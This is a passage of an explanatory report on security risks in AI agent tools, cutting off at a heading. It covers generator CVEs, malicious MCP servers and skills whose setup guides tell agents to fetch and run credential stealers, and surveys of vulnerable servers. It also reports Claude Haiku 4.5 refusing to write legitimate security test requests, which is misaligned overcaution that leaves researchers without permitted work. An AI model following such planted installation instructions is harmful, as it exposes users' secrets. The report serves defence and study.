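The goal of formal verification is certainty that a program has a stated property. Someone writes the property in a mathematical language, a person or a model constructs a proof, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

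The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 such tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the space reserved for some data. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, whereas a fuzz test only samples inputs and so has the limits described above. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat that allowed certain inputs to overflow a buffer, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

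None of this contradicts Rice's theorem, because the method doesn't have to succeed on every program. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove.

The proofs are valuable to someone wrapping one of these libraries because they establish whether a hostile file can corrupt memory through a particular entry point. They cover a single-threaded program, built for RISC-V processors with all its libraries included, running on a mathematical model of Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries at run time) and faulty hardware among the remaining risks. Other entry points and the wrapper itself may still have bugs.

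The property also covers only one kind of harm. The photographer's converter could pass a hostile filename to the shell without any memory error and exit normally. A malicious program could likewise send away a password file without crashing. Freedom from crashes is good evidence against one large class of vulnerable code, but it is little evidence against malicious code and none against unsafe invocation or tool poisoning.

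Proofs can establish more about a program if someone specifies more properties to prove. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved properties such as authentication and the secrecy of the opening key exchange for the machine code of Signal's messaging protocol. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that a user has to trust. One could similarly try to prove that a wrapper opens files only in one folder, or never passes an argument to the shell.

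Both projects work on machine code, which partly answers Thompson's objection, because anything a rigged compiler added would be in the code they examine. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this removes the need to trust the compiler, but notes that one must still trust the mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. Keles would like people to name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

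Automatic generation makes that advice more pressing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that does verification work, warn in *The proof is in the spec* that when a model writes both the specification and the proof, both can be valid without establishing what was intended. In one example, a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model defined *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the condition could never hold, which made the claim provable. They also cite a benchmark in which models' formal descriptions of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

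Proving a repository generator's wrappers correct would raise the same problem. The proof would need a statement of what each tool is supposed to do, and the main source for that is the repository's documentation, which the author of the untrusted code may also have written.

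## Published flaws in the generators themselves

A generator can itself contain vulnerable code. The cases below all come from tools that read OpenAPI specifications, and each has a CVE entry, a numbered public record of one vulnerability in one product. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes these entries with extra information.

Most entries have a severity score from 0 to 10. An analyst calculates it by answering a fixed set of questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something first, and how much the attacker could read, change or shut down. The score does not measure how likely an attack is.

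### Orval: descriptions that turn into code

Orval reads an API specification and writes TypeScript code, usually a client for calling the API. It can also write MCP servers, using a package that dates from April 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *@orval/mcp* (2025).

Each operation in a specification can have a summary, such as "Gets the weather for a city". A generator that copies the summary into a program puts quotation marks around it so that the computer treats it as text. If the summary itself contains a quotation mark, the text ends early and the computer reads whatever follows as code. Programmers prevent this by escaping the text, which means marking such punctuation as literal. NVD's *CVE-2026-22785 Detail* (12 January 2026) reports that Orval copied summaries into MCP servers without proper escaping before version 7.18.0. Someone writing a specification could therefore add code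 to the server, and anyone who ran the server would also run that code.

The attacker could be a dishonest API vendor, someone who had broken into a vendor's website, or the publisher of an unofficial specification. They needed no access to the victim's machine, but the victim had to run Orval on the hostile file and then run the result. GitHub's score of 9.3 does not account for this condition. vuln.today's *Orval*, a vulnerability listing with machine-written summaries, argues that such scores overstate how easily Orval's flaws can be triggered. On an older version of the scale, this kind of flaw scores 9.8 if no user has to act and 8.8 if one does. The lower score suits a developer who chooses each specification by hand, but a pipeline that converts every specification it finds and then tests the output performs the required user action automatically.

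Version 7.18.0 didn't end the problem. Eight days after the first entry came CVE-2026-23947, which GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, describes as a similar flaw in a part of Orval that the first fix hadn't touched. This time the text came from the descriptions of a parameter's permitted values. Orval fixed it in versions 7.19.0 and 8.0.2, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-25141* (2026) records that the fix was incomplete. By late September, vuln.today listed 22 Orval entries:

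| Date in 2026 | Entries | Where the untrusted material came from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 1 | Operation summaries |
| 20 January | 1 | Descriptions of permitted values |
| 23 January | 1 | Fixed values, copied into mock files for testing |
| 30 January | 1 | Descriptions of permitted values again |
| 19 August | 12 | Names, default values, paths and server addresses (11 entries); references to outside files (1 entry) |
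| 23 September | 6 | Operation identifiers, content types, names, paths and default values |

The August entries belong to the same family, with one exception covered below. In 21 of the 22, Orval wrote text from a specification into a program without making it safe. The count overstates the number of separate mistakes, since five of the August entries trace back to a single function. The mistake was still hard to remove because JavaScript has several kinds of quotation mark, as well as comments, and each has its own special characters, so escaping that works in one place can fail in another.

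Eight of the August flaws affected schemas for zod, a library that checks whether data has the expected form. The entries describe generated code in general, but Orval's documentation lists a zod file among the output for an MCP server, so these flaws probably reached MCP servers too. In one case NVD describes, the attacker's code ran as soon as another program loaded the schema, so starting a server could have been enough to trigger it. In OSV's *CVE-2026-62681* (2026), the code ran only when a program called one of the generated request functions, so a test that only started the software would have missed it.

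The original advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-mwr6-3gp8-9jmj* (2026), advised users who couldn't upgrade to check the specification before running Orval. This is sound advice for a short file, but a large specification can list over a thousand operations. The later entries also show that checking only the summaries would have missed most of the ways an attacker could exploit Orval.

### FastMCP: a tool that reaches the whole API

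FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, has a component that creates tools directly from an OpenAPI specification. Its documentation recommends automatic conversion for prototyping, not for giving models a copy of an entire API, on the grounds that models perform better with a curated set of tools. CVE-2026-32871 is a security reason to follow the same advice.

Many API addresses contain a blank, called a path parameter. To fetch a customer's profile, for example, a program might insert the customer's number into `customers/{number}/profile`. As in folder paths, certain characters in a web address mean "go up one level". NVD's *CVE-2026-32871 Detail* explains that FastMCP inserted the value unchanged and then followed any such instructions in the finished address. A crafted value could therefore direct the request to another part of the API, and FastMCP would send it with the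 credentials that the server's owner had configured.

Suppose a company gives an agent a single tool for reading customer profiles, but for convenience sets up the server with an administrator's key. The API checks the key, not the tool list, and this key works for every request the API supports. Only the fixed part of the address limited the agent to reading profiles, as the tool list implied, and the flaw let an attacker change that part.

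GitLab's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) notes that an attacker could reach addresses missing from the specification, such as internal administration pages. This defeats the selection described earlier, because calls are no longer limited to the operations that developers chose to expose. An attacker can change the address but not the HTTP method, so a tool for reading can still send only GET requests. This gives some protection, although some APIs also use GET for actions that can do harm. A key that could only read profiles would have protected the company much better.

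The attacker needed to control the parameter's value, not the specification. Any user of a shared server could supply that value, and a stranger could supply it to a private server through a web page, as with the photographer's image converter. GitHub scored the flaw 10.0, the maximum. Its ratings on the individual scoring criteria were the same as for the first Orval flaw, except that it also counted severe harm to systems other than the vulnerable one.

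The fix encodes the value, so that special characters are read as part of a name and not as directions. FastMCP's *Changelog* (2026) dates the corrected version, 3.2.0, to 30 March, three days before the CVE entry appeared. OSV's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) lists affected versions back to 0.1.0 but does not record which version introduced the flaw. According to FastMCP's documentation, the component first appeared in version 3.0.0, so the list may include versions that were never vulnerable.

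### References that fetch private files

A specification can refer to a definition stored in another file, which the generator then fetches. NVD's *CVE-2026-39885 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in mcp-from-openapi, a library in the FrontMCP framework. Before version 2.3.0, the library followed every reference, including those to local files and private network addresses. A hostile specification could make the machine doing the conversion read a private file or contact an internal service.

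Three other projects had the same weakness of fetching whatever an untrusted file referenced. FastMCP restricted references to local ones in version 3.2.0. The exceptional Orval entry from August is another case, and according to NewReleases' *github orval-labs/orval v8.22.0*, Orval now requires users to approve outside references explicitly, even though the change broke existing set-ups. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54663* (2026) describes a July case in swagger-typescript-api, which generates API clients.

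### Where an inspector would have had to look

| What the inspector examines | Orval's unescaped text | FastMCP's unencoded parameters | Unrestricted references |
|---|---|---|---|
| The API's own source code | No sign of the flaw | No sign of the flaw, though it shows what else a request could reach | No sign of the flaw |
| The specification | Shows the attacker's code, if the inspector checks every field | An honest specification looks the same | Shows the suspicious references |
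| The generator's source code | Shows the missing escaping | Shows the missing encoding | Shows the missing restriction |
| The generated code | Shows the attacker's code | Little to see, because FastMCP's shared library builds each request | Too late, because the generator has already fetched the file |
| The running server | Reveals the attack only if the code runs during the test | Reveals the flaw only if a tester tries a suitable value and watches the requests | Too late, unless the server converts the specification as it starts |

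The generator's source code is the only place where all three flaws are visible. Taint analysis suits them well because they are unintentional. However, someone checking whether an API is safe to convert will naturally inspect the API and its specification, and in the FastMCP case both could be faultless.

A tester could also have found the Orval flaws without hostile input, by filling a specification with ordinary punctuation. Text that ends too early usually stops the generated program from compiling, so a summary containing the wrong kind of quotation mark would probably have exposed the problem.

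### One mistake, many servers

In all of these cases the generator treated its input as safe. That was reasonable for developers generating a client for their own company's API, and vuln.today considers teams that use only their own specifications not realistically exposed. It is not reasonable when the specification comes from a stranger or a model chooses the parameters.

A flaw in a generator also ends up in every wrapper it produces. If 100 teams each write a wrapper by hand, and each has a 5% chance of forgetting to encode parameters, an average of five wrappers will have the flaw, and the chance that all 100 will is practically zero. If the teams instead use one generator, whose developer had the same 5% chance of forgetting, the average is still five, but either all of the wrappers have the flaw or none do. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular generator can use the same technique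 against every server built with it, so attackers have more reason to look for one.

FastMCP's flaw affected any server with a suitable path parameter, however carefully the vendor had written the specification. Despite Orval's flaws, a clean specification still produced a clean server, so the danger grew with the number of people who converted the same hostile file and the number of outside files each of them converted.

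The concentration also helps defenders, because one review can cover the code behind thousands of tools and one correction can protect every future server. Existing servers are harder to repair. A FastMCP user must install the new version and restart the server. Updating Orval doesn't change the files it has already written, so the user must regenerate them, after replacing the specification if it was hostile. People who never read their servers' code may not follow security announcements about the generator either.

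Repository generators such as Code2MCP use a model to write each wrapper, so the same mistake could look slightly different in each one. Correcting the generator's instructions might prevent new cases, but an inspector would have no single faulty line to search for.

### What the entries leave out

An advisory establishes that a flaw existed and how it worked, but not how often anyone exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a label for known exploitation. For the first Orval flaw, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-22785* (2026) shows this label as "none", even though the advisory contains an example attack. For the FastMCP flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) shows "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that example code is public. Neither label counts victims. GCVE's record for CVE-2026-23947 also includes an estimate from a statistical model, which in October 2026 put the chance of exploitation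 within the following 30 days at about 0.8%. This forecast can't show whether past attacks on developers' own machines went unnoticed.

The entries also don't show how many flaws remain unreported. FastMCP's changelog lists 14 security changes in version 3.2.0, but only three include a public vulnerability number, although some of the others may have entries elsewhere. The security company Aikido (2026) reported another FastMCP flaw in March, before it had a CVE number. A server built from a specification could send the login credentials it received from a user to the outside API, instead of the key meant for that API. Version 3.0.2 fixed this.

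Counts of entries are also a poor way to compare generators. Eighteen of Orval's 22 entries appeared on two days, which suggests that someone searched its code systematically. A generator may have no entries because it is well written or because nobody has searched its code that way.

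## Incidents: malicious tools found in circulation

The flaws in Orval and FastMCP were mistakes, but some people publish harmful tools on purpose. Security companies found the tools described here on public sites, where anyone could install them. Some were MCP servers, and others were agent skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability.

### Fake servers that acted before any tool call

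On 26 November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported two MCP servers on GitHub that infected Windows computers as soon as an agent started them. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) says the servers posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. They offered to check a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility. A user had to copy one from GitHub and add it to an agent application such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

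Starting the server also started a hidden task. In Apiiro's isolated test, this task fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds after the first launch. The program stole passwords and wallet data. A second program watched the clipboard and replaced any copied cryptocurrency address with one of 23 others, so that the user's payment would go to the attackers.

Approval prompts for tool calls gave no protection, because the client has to start a local server before it can request the list of tools or call one. The malware would have infected even a user who refused every call, so the decision that mattered was whether to add the server to the application. A more cautious model wouldn't have helped, because the malware didn't rely on a poisoned description or a flaw in the agent.

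The two servers were a small part of a larger operation. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the operation had 36 live repositories when Apiiro reported it, most of them lures such as trading bots and wallet tools. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, at mid-November prices. This total covers the whole operation and excludes transfers between the attackers' own wallets. Victims could have lost more than these addresses received. For example, Apiiro found three other wallets that someone had emptied within three minutes after they received just enough to cover the transaction fees, which suggests that the attackers held the keys. Apiiro did not publish a count of victims.

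The attackers also faked popularity. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot had written 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look active. When Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub, one of these repositories came first in 18.

The attackers published these servers only on GitHub, so they were missed by scanners that watch package registries, the public sites from which programmers install ready-made code. Static inspection could have found the hidden task in the start-up code. ThreatRoundup also advises treating large binary files in a Python project as a warning sign. The stealing program arrived over the network, so reading the repository wouldn't have revealed what it did. Running the server on an isolated Windows machine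 revealed this in under a minute, though a test in a Linux container might have shown much less.

### Skills that changed after publication

Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security company Zenity, found skills that impersonated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and were clean when first published. According to its *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the attacker copied Paperclip's entire repository into a GitHub organization with a similar name on 2 July 2026. Three days later the copied skills, still identical to the originals, appeared on skills.sh, a public registry run by the company Vercel.

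On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the copied server software, and on 11 July added a setup guide to the skills. The guide told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server and run it as part of the installation. That program searched more than 100 places for secrets, including cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent out what it found. The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. An agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip, although several of the skills directed it to the guide.

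Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills with a live agent in a contained environment. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing about them. By then the skills had been malicious for about three weeks. The same attacker had also put two packages containing a similar stealer on PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. This suggests that skill registries had much weaker checks than package registries, although the comparison isn't exact because the packages contained the stealing code, whereas the skills only told the agent where to get it.

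The skills had accumulated more than 1.7 million installs on skills.sh. That number is much larger than the number of victims could be, for several reasons:

- It adds up the installs of every skill in the family. Zenity Labs shows several individual counters near 300,000, which is what one would expect if most installations included the whole set.
- One person can install a skill many times, on several machines or through an automated process.
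- Some installs date from the days when the skills were clean.
- An installed skill did harm only if the agent followed the setup guide or the user ran the attacker's copy of Paperclip.

But the counter doesn't include copies obtained elsewhere, and Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may still exist in other repositories. The count shows that the skills were prominent on the registry, but nobody knows how many machines they infected.

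In a press release on 6 August, Zenity (2026) also described a skill that had passed 250,000 installs over several months without detection. The company argued that static inspection misses skills that fetch harmful content only when they run. This is partly true of the Paperclip copies, which didn't contain the stealer itself. But they did contain a plain-text command to download and run an unknown program, which a scanner that read every file could have flagged. False alarms would have been the harder problem, because legitimate setup guides sometimes contain similar commands.

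### An email tool with one extra line

The best-known early case is postmark-mcp, from September 2025. It let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the problem, someone had taken the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it under the same name on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark confirmed that it was not involved and had never published its server on npm.

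The attack left almost nothing for the agent or its user to notice. The tool added the extra address after the model had made its call, so a user who approved an email would have seen the right recipient and text, and the email then arrived normally.

The postmark-mcp package seems to have become malicious two days after its first upload, though Koi wrote that such a tool can be legitimate for months first. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. OSV published a public record of the malware, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

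The package's short life also affects estimates of its reach. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organizations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through it. Koi treated each download as a separate organization and presents the result as a guess. Paubox reports a total of only 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm.

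Koi's researchers examined version 1.0.16 after the company's automated system flagged a change in its behaviour. Static inspection could have found the malicious line by comparing the package with the previous version or with Postmark's own code. A dynamic test could have found it if the tester had sent an email and checked all the recipients, but neither method would have found anything wrong with version 1.0.15.

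### Fake prerequisites on ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills that work with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In early 2026 Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, assisted by an OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills then on the site. Koi (2026) reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of these appeared to belong to a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and the number of malicious skills had risen to 824.

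The campaign's skills were advertised for many purposes, such as tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarizing YouTube videos or updating other software. Their documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, which was actually malware. On Apple computers, it stole passwords, browser data and wallets.

Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026) shows how an attack can reach a user through an agent. The user asks the agent to check their email. The agent loads a skill whose instructions list another program as a requirement, and passes the download link to the user. The user installs the malware because the request comes from their own assistant.

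Of the 341 skills in Koi's first audit, 338 relied on instructions of this kind, and only three had the harmful behaviour in their own code. Two of the three searched a prediction market as promised, but an ordinary search also gave the attacker control of the computer. The third was disguised as a weather tool and sent out the agent's configuration file, which can contain secret keys.

A static scanner that examined only code would therefore have missed nearly all of the 341. A scanner that also read the documentation would have had a much easier task, because the campaign's skills used nearly identical tactics. Dynamic inspection would have needed a tester or agent to follow the instructions and install the prerequisite.

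### How the cases differ

| Case | State when first published | Where the harm was | What triggered it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake GitHub servers | Apparently hostile | Code | Starting the server | Investigation by a security company |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Clean for six days | Text, plus code in the copied repository | Usually an agent following the setup guide | Analysts running skills in bulk |
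| postmark-mcp | Clean for 15 versions | One line of code | Sending an email | Automated alert, then analysts |
| ClawHub skills | Apparently hostile | Almost always text | Usually a user installing the "prerequisite" | Audit of the whole marketplace |

An inspector who checked each tool only on the day it appeared would have approved both postmark-mcp and the Paperclip copies. Pinning the version and inspecting each update address this problem, and a later section covers both.

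Checking the publisher would have helped with the same two cases, because both impersonated a known project, but it doesn't help when attackers take over the real project. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes how packages of MemOS, a genuine memory framework for agents, began installing programs that stole developers' secrets.

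As far as the published accounts show, none of the discoveries in the table began with a victim's complaint. Victims have little to notice when a program copies their passwords, and those who later lose money may have no reason to connect the loss with an agent tool.

### The limits of incident reports

Incident reports cover only attacks that someone discovered and chose to publish. They show that malicious agent tools exist and how they work, but not what share of tools are malicious or how likely a particular user is to encounter one. Estimates vary even for a single marketplace. Koi's first audit classed about 12% of ClawHub's skills as malicious, while Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for OpenClaw skills in the first few weeks.

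Most of those who found these tools also sell protection against them. Koi ends its report on postmark-mcp by promoting its own product and introduced a free scanner in its ClawHub report, and Zenity launched a free service for running suspicious skills on the day of its press release. This gives them a reason to emphasize large numbers, such as 1.7 million installs. What they sell may also affect which attacks they find, since a company that monitors updates will tend to find tools that change, and one that runs skills will tend to find skills that misbehave when run.

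The basic facts have support beyond the companies' own accounts. Postmark confirmed the impersonation, and Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip copies. The estimates of reach have much less independent support.

### What a generator would find

In these incidents, people installed finished servers and skills, and no victim was reported to have used an automatic generator. The incidents show what kind of material a generator could pick up from public sites, but not that generators have already spread malware.

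ToolRosella's search ranks repositories mainly by stars, which the attackers in Apiiro's case had faked. Apiiro chose its own search terms, so a search for scientific software might well turn up fewer hostile results. But the security company Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as agent skills or MCP servers. It also warns of attacks that target agents as they search for new capabilities, when there may be no person looking at the results.

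The copied Paperclip repository would have been a particularly difficult case because it contained a complete, working program, so tools made from it could have passed functional tests. The malicious code ran at the start of several ordinary operations, even if the operation then failed, and from 30 July it could also run during installation. A generator could therefore have triggered it before finishing the conversion. ToolRosella handles Python and Paperclip's server is written in TypeScript, but the same technique works in either language.

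Attackers have also tampered with a code generator. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious release of a program that writes client code from OpenAPI specifications. The malware ran on installation, collected cloud credentials and spread to other packages. The release had valid provenance, npm's signed record of where a package was built. This generator makes code for web applications, not agent tools, but a developer who inspected only the API specification would have missed the malware.

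## Surveys of public MCP servers

Surveys give a better indication than incident reports of what share of tools are unsafe, because researchers start with a large collection of MCP servers and check all of them or a sample for problems. They look mostly for vulnerable code, not malice.

Results from surveys of public MCP servers range from weaknesses in 86% of repositories to one new flaw for every 376 repositories. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted. A listing is a registry entry, and two registries may list the same server. A repository can contain several servers, a server usually offers several tools, and one tool can set off several warnings. A warning becomes a confirmed flaw only when someone shows that the flaw is real, ideally by exploiting it in a test.

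### Warnings from static analysis

In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) examined 222 Python repositories, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. They used two static analysis tools, GitHub's CodeQL and Joern, to search the code for patterns of weakness. They checked that the 54 Joern queries, which a language model drafted, ran properly, but they don't report how often the resulting warnings were correct. They also ran a Cisco scanner on some of the repositories, limited to five files in each.

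The tools raised at least one warning in 191 repositories (86.0%). They raised 15,962 warnings in all, or about 84 per flagged repository. The paper does not report how many of these an attacker could exploit.

Nearly half of the warnings (45.7%) concern missing authorization or missing authentication, where the code doesn't check what a caller is allowed to do or who the caller is. Either can be serious on a server open to the internet. A local server usually takes calls only from the agent application that started it, so it may need neither check. The warnings don't distinguish these two cases because the analysis covered only the code, not how people deploy it.

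Kumar and colleagues also place 47.6% of the flagged repositories in a "High" risk band and 18.3% in "Very High". They based the bands on scores calculated from general ratings of each type of weakness and the number of warnings, then rescaled so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 100. The bands therefore rank the repositories against each other, and a much safer collection would also have had a repository at 100.

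### Warnings tested by running the server

A larger survey by Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, went on to test its warnings. They collected 47,647 GitHub repositories and removed clients, development kits, copies and other unsuitable projects, which left 39,884 servers in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. Their system uses CodeQL for taint analysis, starting from the parameters of each tool. It looks for three kinds of flaw:

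- command injection
- path traversal, in which an argument leads to files outside the intended folder
- server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes the server send requests to addresses it shouldn't contact, such as those on a private network

For each warning, the system identifies which tool contains the suspicious code. A language model then writes a plain-language request, which an agent carries out on a monitored copy of the server. If the test value doesn't reach the dangerous operation, the model revises the request and tries again. Agents often "corrected" odd-looking values before passing them on, and one flaw took eight rounds to confirm.

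This revealed 106 previously unknown flaws, each with an observable effect, and 67 had CVE numbers by the time of the paper. One was in bytebot, a computer-control agent with 11,000 stars. Its file-writing tool passed the file's path to a shell with full administrator rights inside its container.

At most 0.27% of the repositories had a counted flaw, assuming each flaw was in a different repository. The flaw count is a minimum, not an estimate of how many servers are vulnerable, because it leaves out flaws that were already public, other kinds such as SQL injection (where text that should be data reaches a database as a command), and servers that wouldn't start in the test environment. It also leaves out tools whose purpose is to run commands.

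A test that triggers no flaw is also weak evidence of safety, because the result depends heavily on which models do the testing. Sun and colleagues tried 25 combinations of five models on 130 servers with known flaws. Depending on the combination, the system triggered a flaw on anywhere from 0 to 88 servers. The count was close to zero whenever Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write the test requests, because it usually refused.

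With the larger GPT-5.4, the system succeeded on 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers and raised no alarms on 130 others that two experts had judged free of such flaws. But 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test set because the system itself had discovered their flaws. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to kinds of flaw that the system doesn't look for, so all ten were presumably among the 63 servers whose flaws other people had found. In that case, it would have caught 53 of those 63, or 84%.

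Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, concentrated on one kind of harm, tools that can be steered into revealing files outside their proper scope. Their counts change units several times along the way:

| Stage | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue from nine registries | 21,097 | Listings |
| Local open-source servers that the researchers tried to start | 7,222 | Servers |
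| Servers that started and revealed their tools | 4,806 | Servers |
| Static analysis returned a result | 4,292 | Servers |
| Static analysis raised a warning | 2,818 | Servers |
| Warnings on those servers | 10,304 | Warnings |
| Candidates chosen for a replay test | Not reported | – |
| Confirmed by replay | 150 | Pairs of a tool and a sandbox policy |

The static stage uses a language model to trace path parameters to file operations and look for missing or faulty checks. To confirm a warning, the researchers planted a fake credential outside the folders the tool should need. A malicious call had to reveal the credential without a sandbox and fail inside one, while an ordinary call had to work inside the sandbox. In 136 of the 150 confirmed cases, the evidence was an exact match with the planted text. The other 14 relied on different signs, such as a file the tool had written.

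These numbers can't show what share of warnings survived replay, because a warning isn't a tool-policy pair and nobody outside the project knows how many candidates the researchers replayed. But the 150 cases in the table can involve at most 150 servers, so replay confirmed a flaw on no more than 5.3% of the 2,818 flagged servers. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, since many may never have been replayed.

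The mix of problems also differed between the warnings and the confirmed cases. Missing checks made up 36.4% of the warnings, and faulty checks or similar bypasses made up 61.6%. Only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases (25%) involved getting past a check in the code. This suggests that warnings about missing checks were more likely to be confirmed, although the replayed candidates were not a random sample.

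A confirmed flaw in Anthropic's Git server shows what running a server can add to inspection. One tool, which adds files to the next saved change, accepted files from outside the repository. Another tool, which displays pending changes, would then return their contents. Neither call looks like an attempt to read a password file, and the missing check was partly in a library the server used. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.14.

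Huang and colleagues had to infer which files each tool should be able to reach, partly with a language model, and they didn't measure how accurate those inferences were. If they set a tool's limits too narrowly, they could have counted legitimate file access as a flaw. They also report that 16.4% of the servers they started can handle files even though their main category is something else. A memory tool, for example, has good reason to save files, so this figure isn't a vulnerability rate.

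### Language models as auditors

A language model can also read the code and look for flaws of any kind. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, tried this for the security company Trend Micro on 19,077 repositories:

1. An agent running Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. In every report the researchers spot-checked, it had treated any potential issue as a vulnerability, despite instructions not to.
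2. The same model, with a more critical prompt, reduced the list to just over 15,000.
3. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287 and gave it to an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438.
4. They reviewed those 438 by hand and judged 93 to be exploitable.

About four in five of the flaws that had passed three rounds of automated review therefore failed human review. In 56.4% of the 438, the model had failed to account for the context, for example by flagging that an attacker could write to a database when the server already allowed that. Another 17% were reports of missing authentication, which the prompt had excluded. A further 5.3% were real but very unlikely to be exploited.

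Of the remaining 93 flaws, 26% were SQL injections, 22.5% let an attacker run code, and 19% were path traversals. The code-execution flaws often came from wrappers around well-known command-line programs, as in the example of the photographer's image converter.

The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the candidate flaws sampled. Oliveira and Fiser multiply this share by 19,000 repositories to estimate a total of about 770, with a range from 600 to 1,650. They describe this total as vulnerabilities in some places and repositories in others. Because the 4.1% is a share of candidate flaws, it should be applied to the list of just over 15,000 candidates, which gives about 610 flaws.

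The number of affected repositories is probably lower still. The 93 flaws appear to come from 68 repositories. The sample contained about 15% of the candidates, so any repository with a real flaw among the candidates had at least a 15% chance of being one of those 68. This suggests at most about 450 affected repositories, or 2.4% of the total. Real flaws that the models missed or rejected would raise the figure, and nobody reviewed the 1,849 candidates that Claude discarded.

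### Probing live servers

Source code doesn't show how a running server is configured or what its network allows. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) scanned the public internet for MCP servers four times in July 2026, confirmed 640, and ran security tests on 414 of them.

Of those 414, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account. A server without OAuth can still require an API key or another kind of token, so this figure doesn't measure how many were open to anyone. Only one scan counted servers that let callers use tools without a credential, and it found 106 of 464 (22.8%). The share open in practice may be higher, since some of the tokens Padilla encountered were predictable or empty.

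Across the 640 servers, 687 tools advertised the ability to run shell commands without authentication. Padilla identified them mainly from their names, descriptions and parameters, and ran only harmless probes. Some may work only inside a disposable container, where an attacker could do less damage. Padilla doesn't report how many servers offered these tools, and one server can offer several.

The automated tests also reported possible command injection on 38 servers and signs of tool poisoning on 47, but Padilla cautions that their accuracy is not yet known. Manual checks confirmed 68 vulnerabilities across all categories. That count is more reliable, although one person did all the checking.

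Even a live test can be inconclusive. Padilla gave a server that fetches web pages the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and Padilla concluded that the server could reach the address. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, but a connection that failed slowly could cause the same delay. Retrieving the contents would have settled the question, but Padilla deliberately didn't do so.

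Three days after the third scan, 193 of the 464 servers it had confirmed (41.6%) were gone. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as experiments and automated test runs. Some of the apparent loss may come from the scanner. Between the second and third scans, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, while the list of candidate addresses grew only from 3,485 to 3,948, which suggests the scanner was better at confirming servers on some days than on others. The servers with the most serious problems disappeared less often, with 9 of 41 gone by the fourth scan.

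The survey covers only servers that accept connections over the internet, so it excludes those that run on the user's own computer, as converted repositories often do.

### Judging tools by their descriptions

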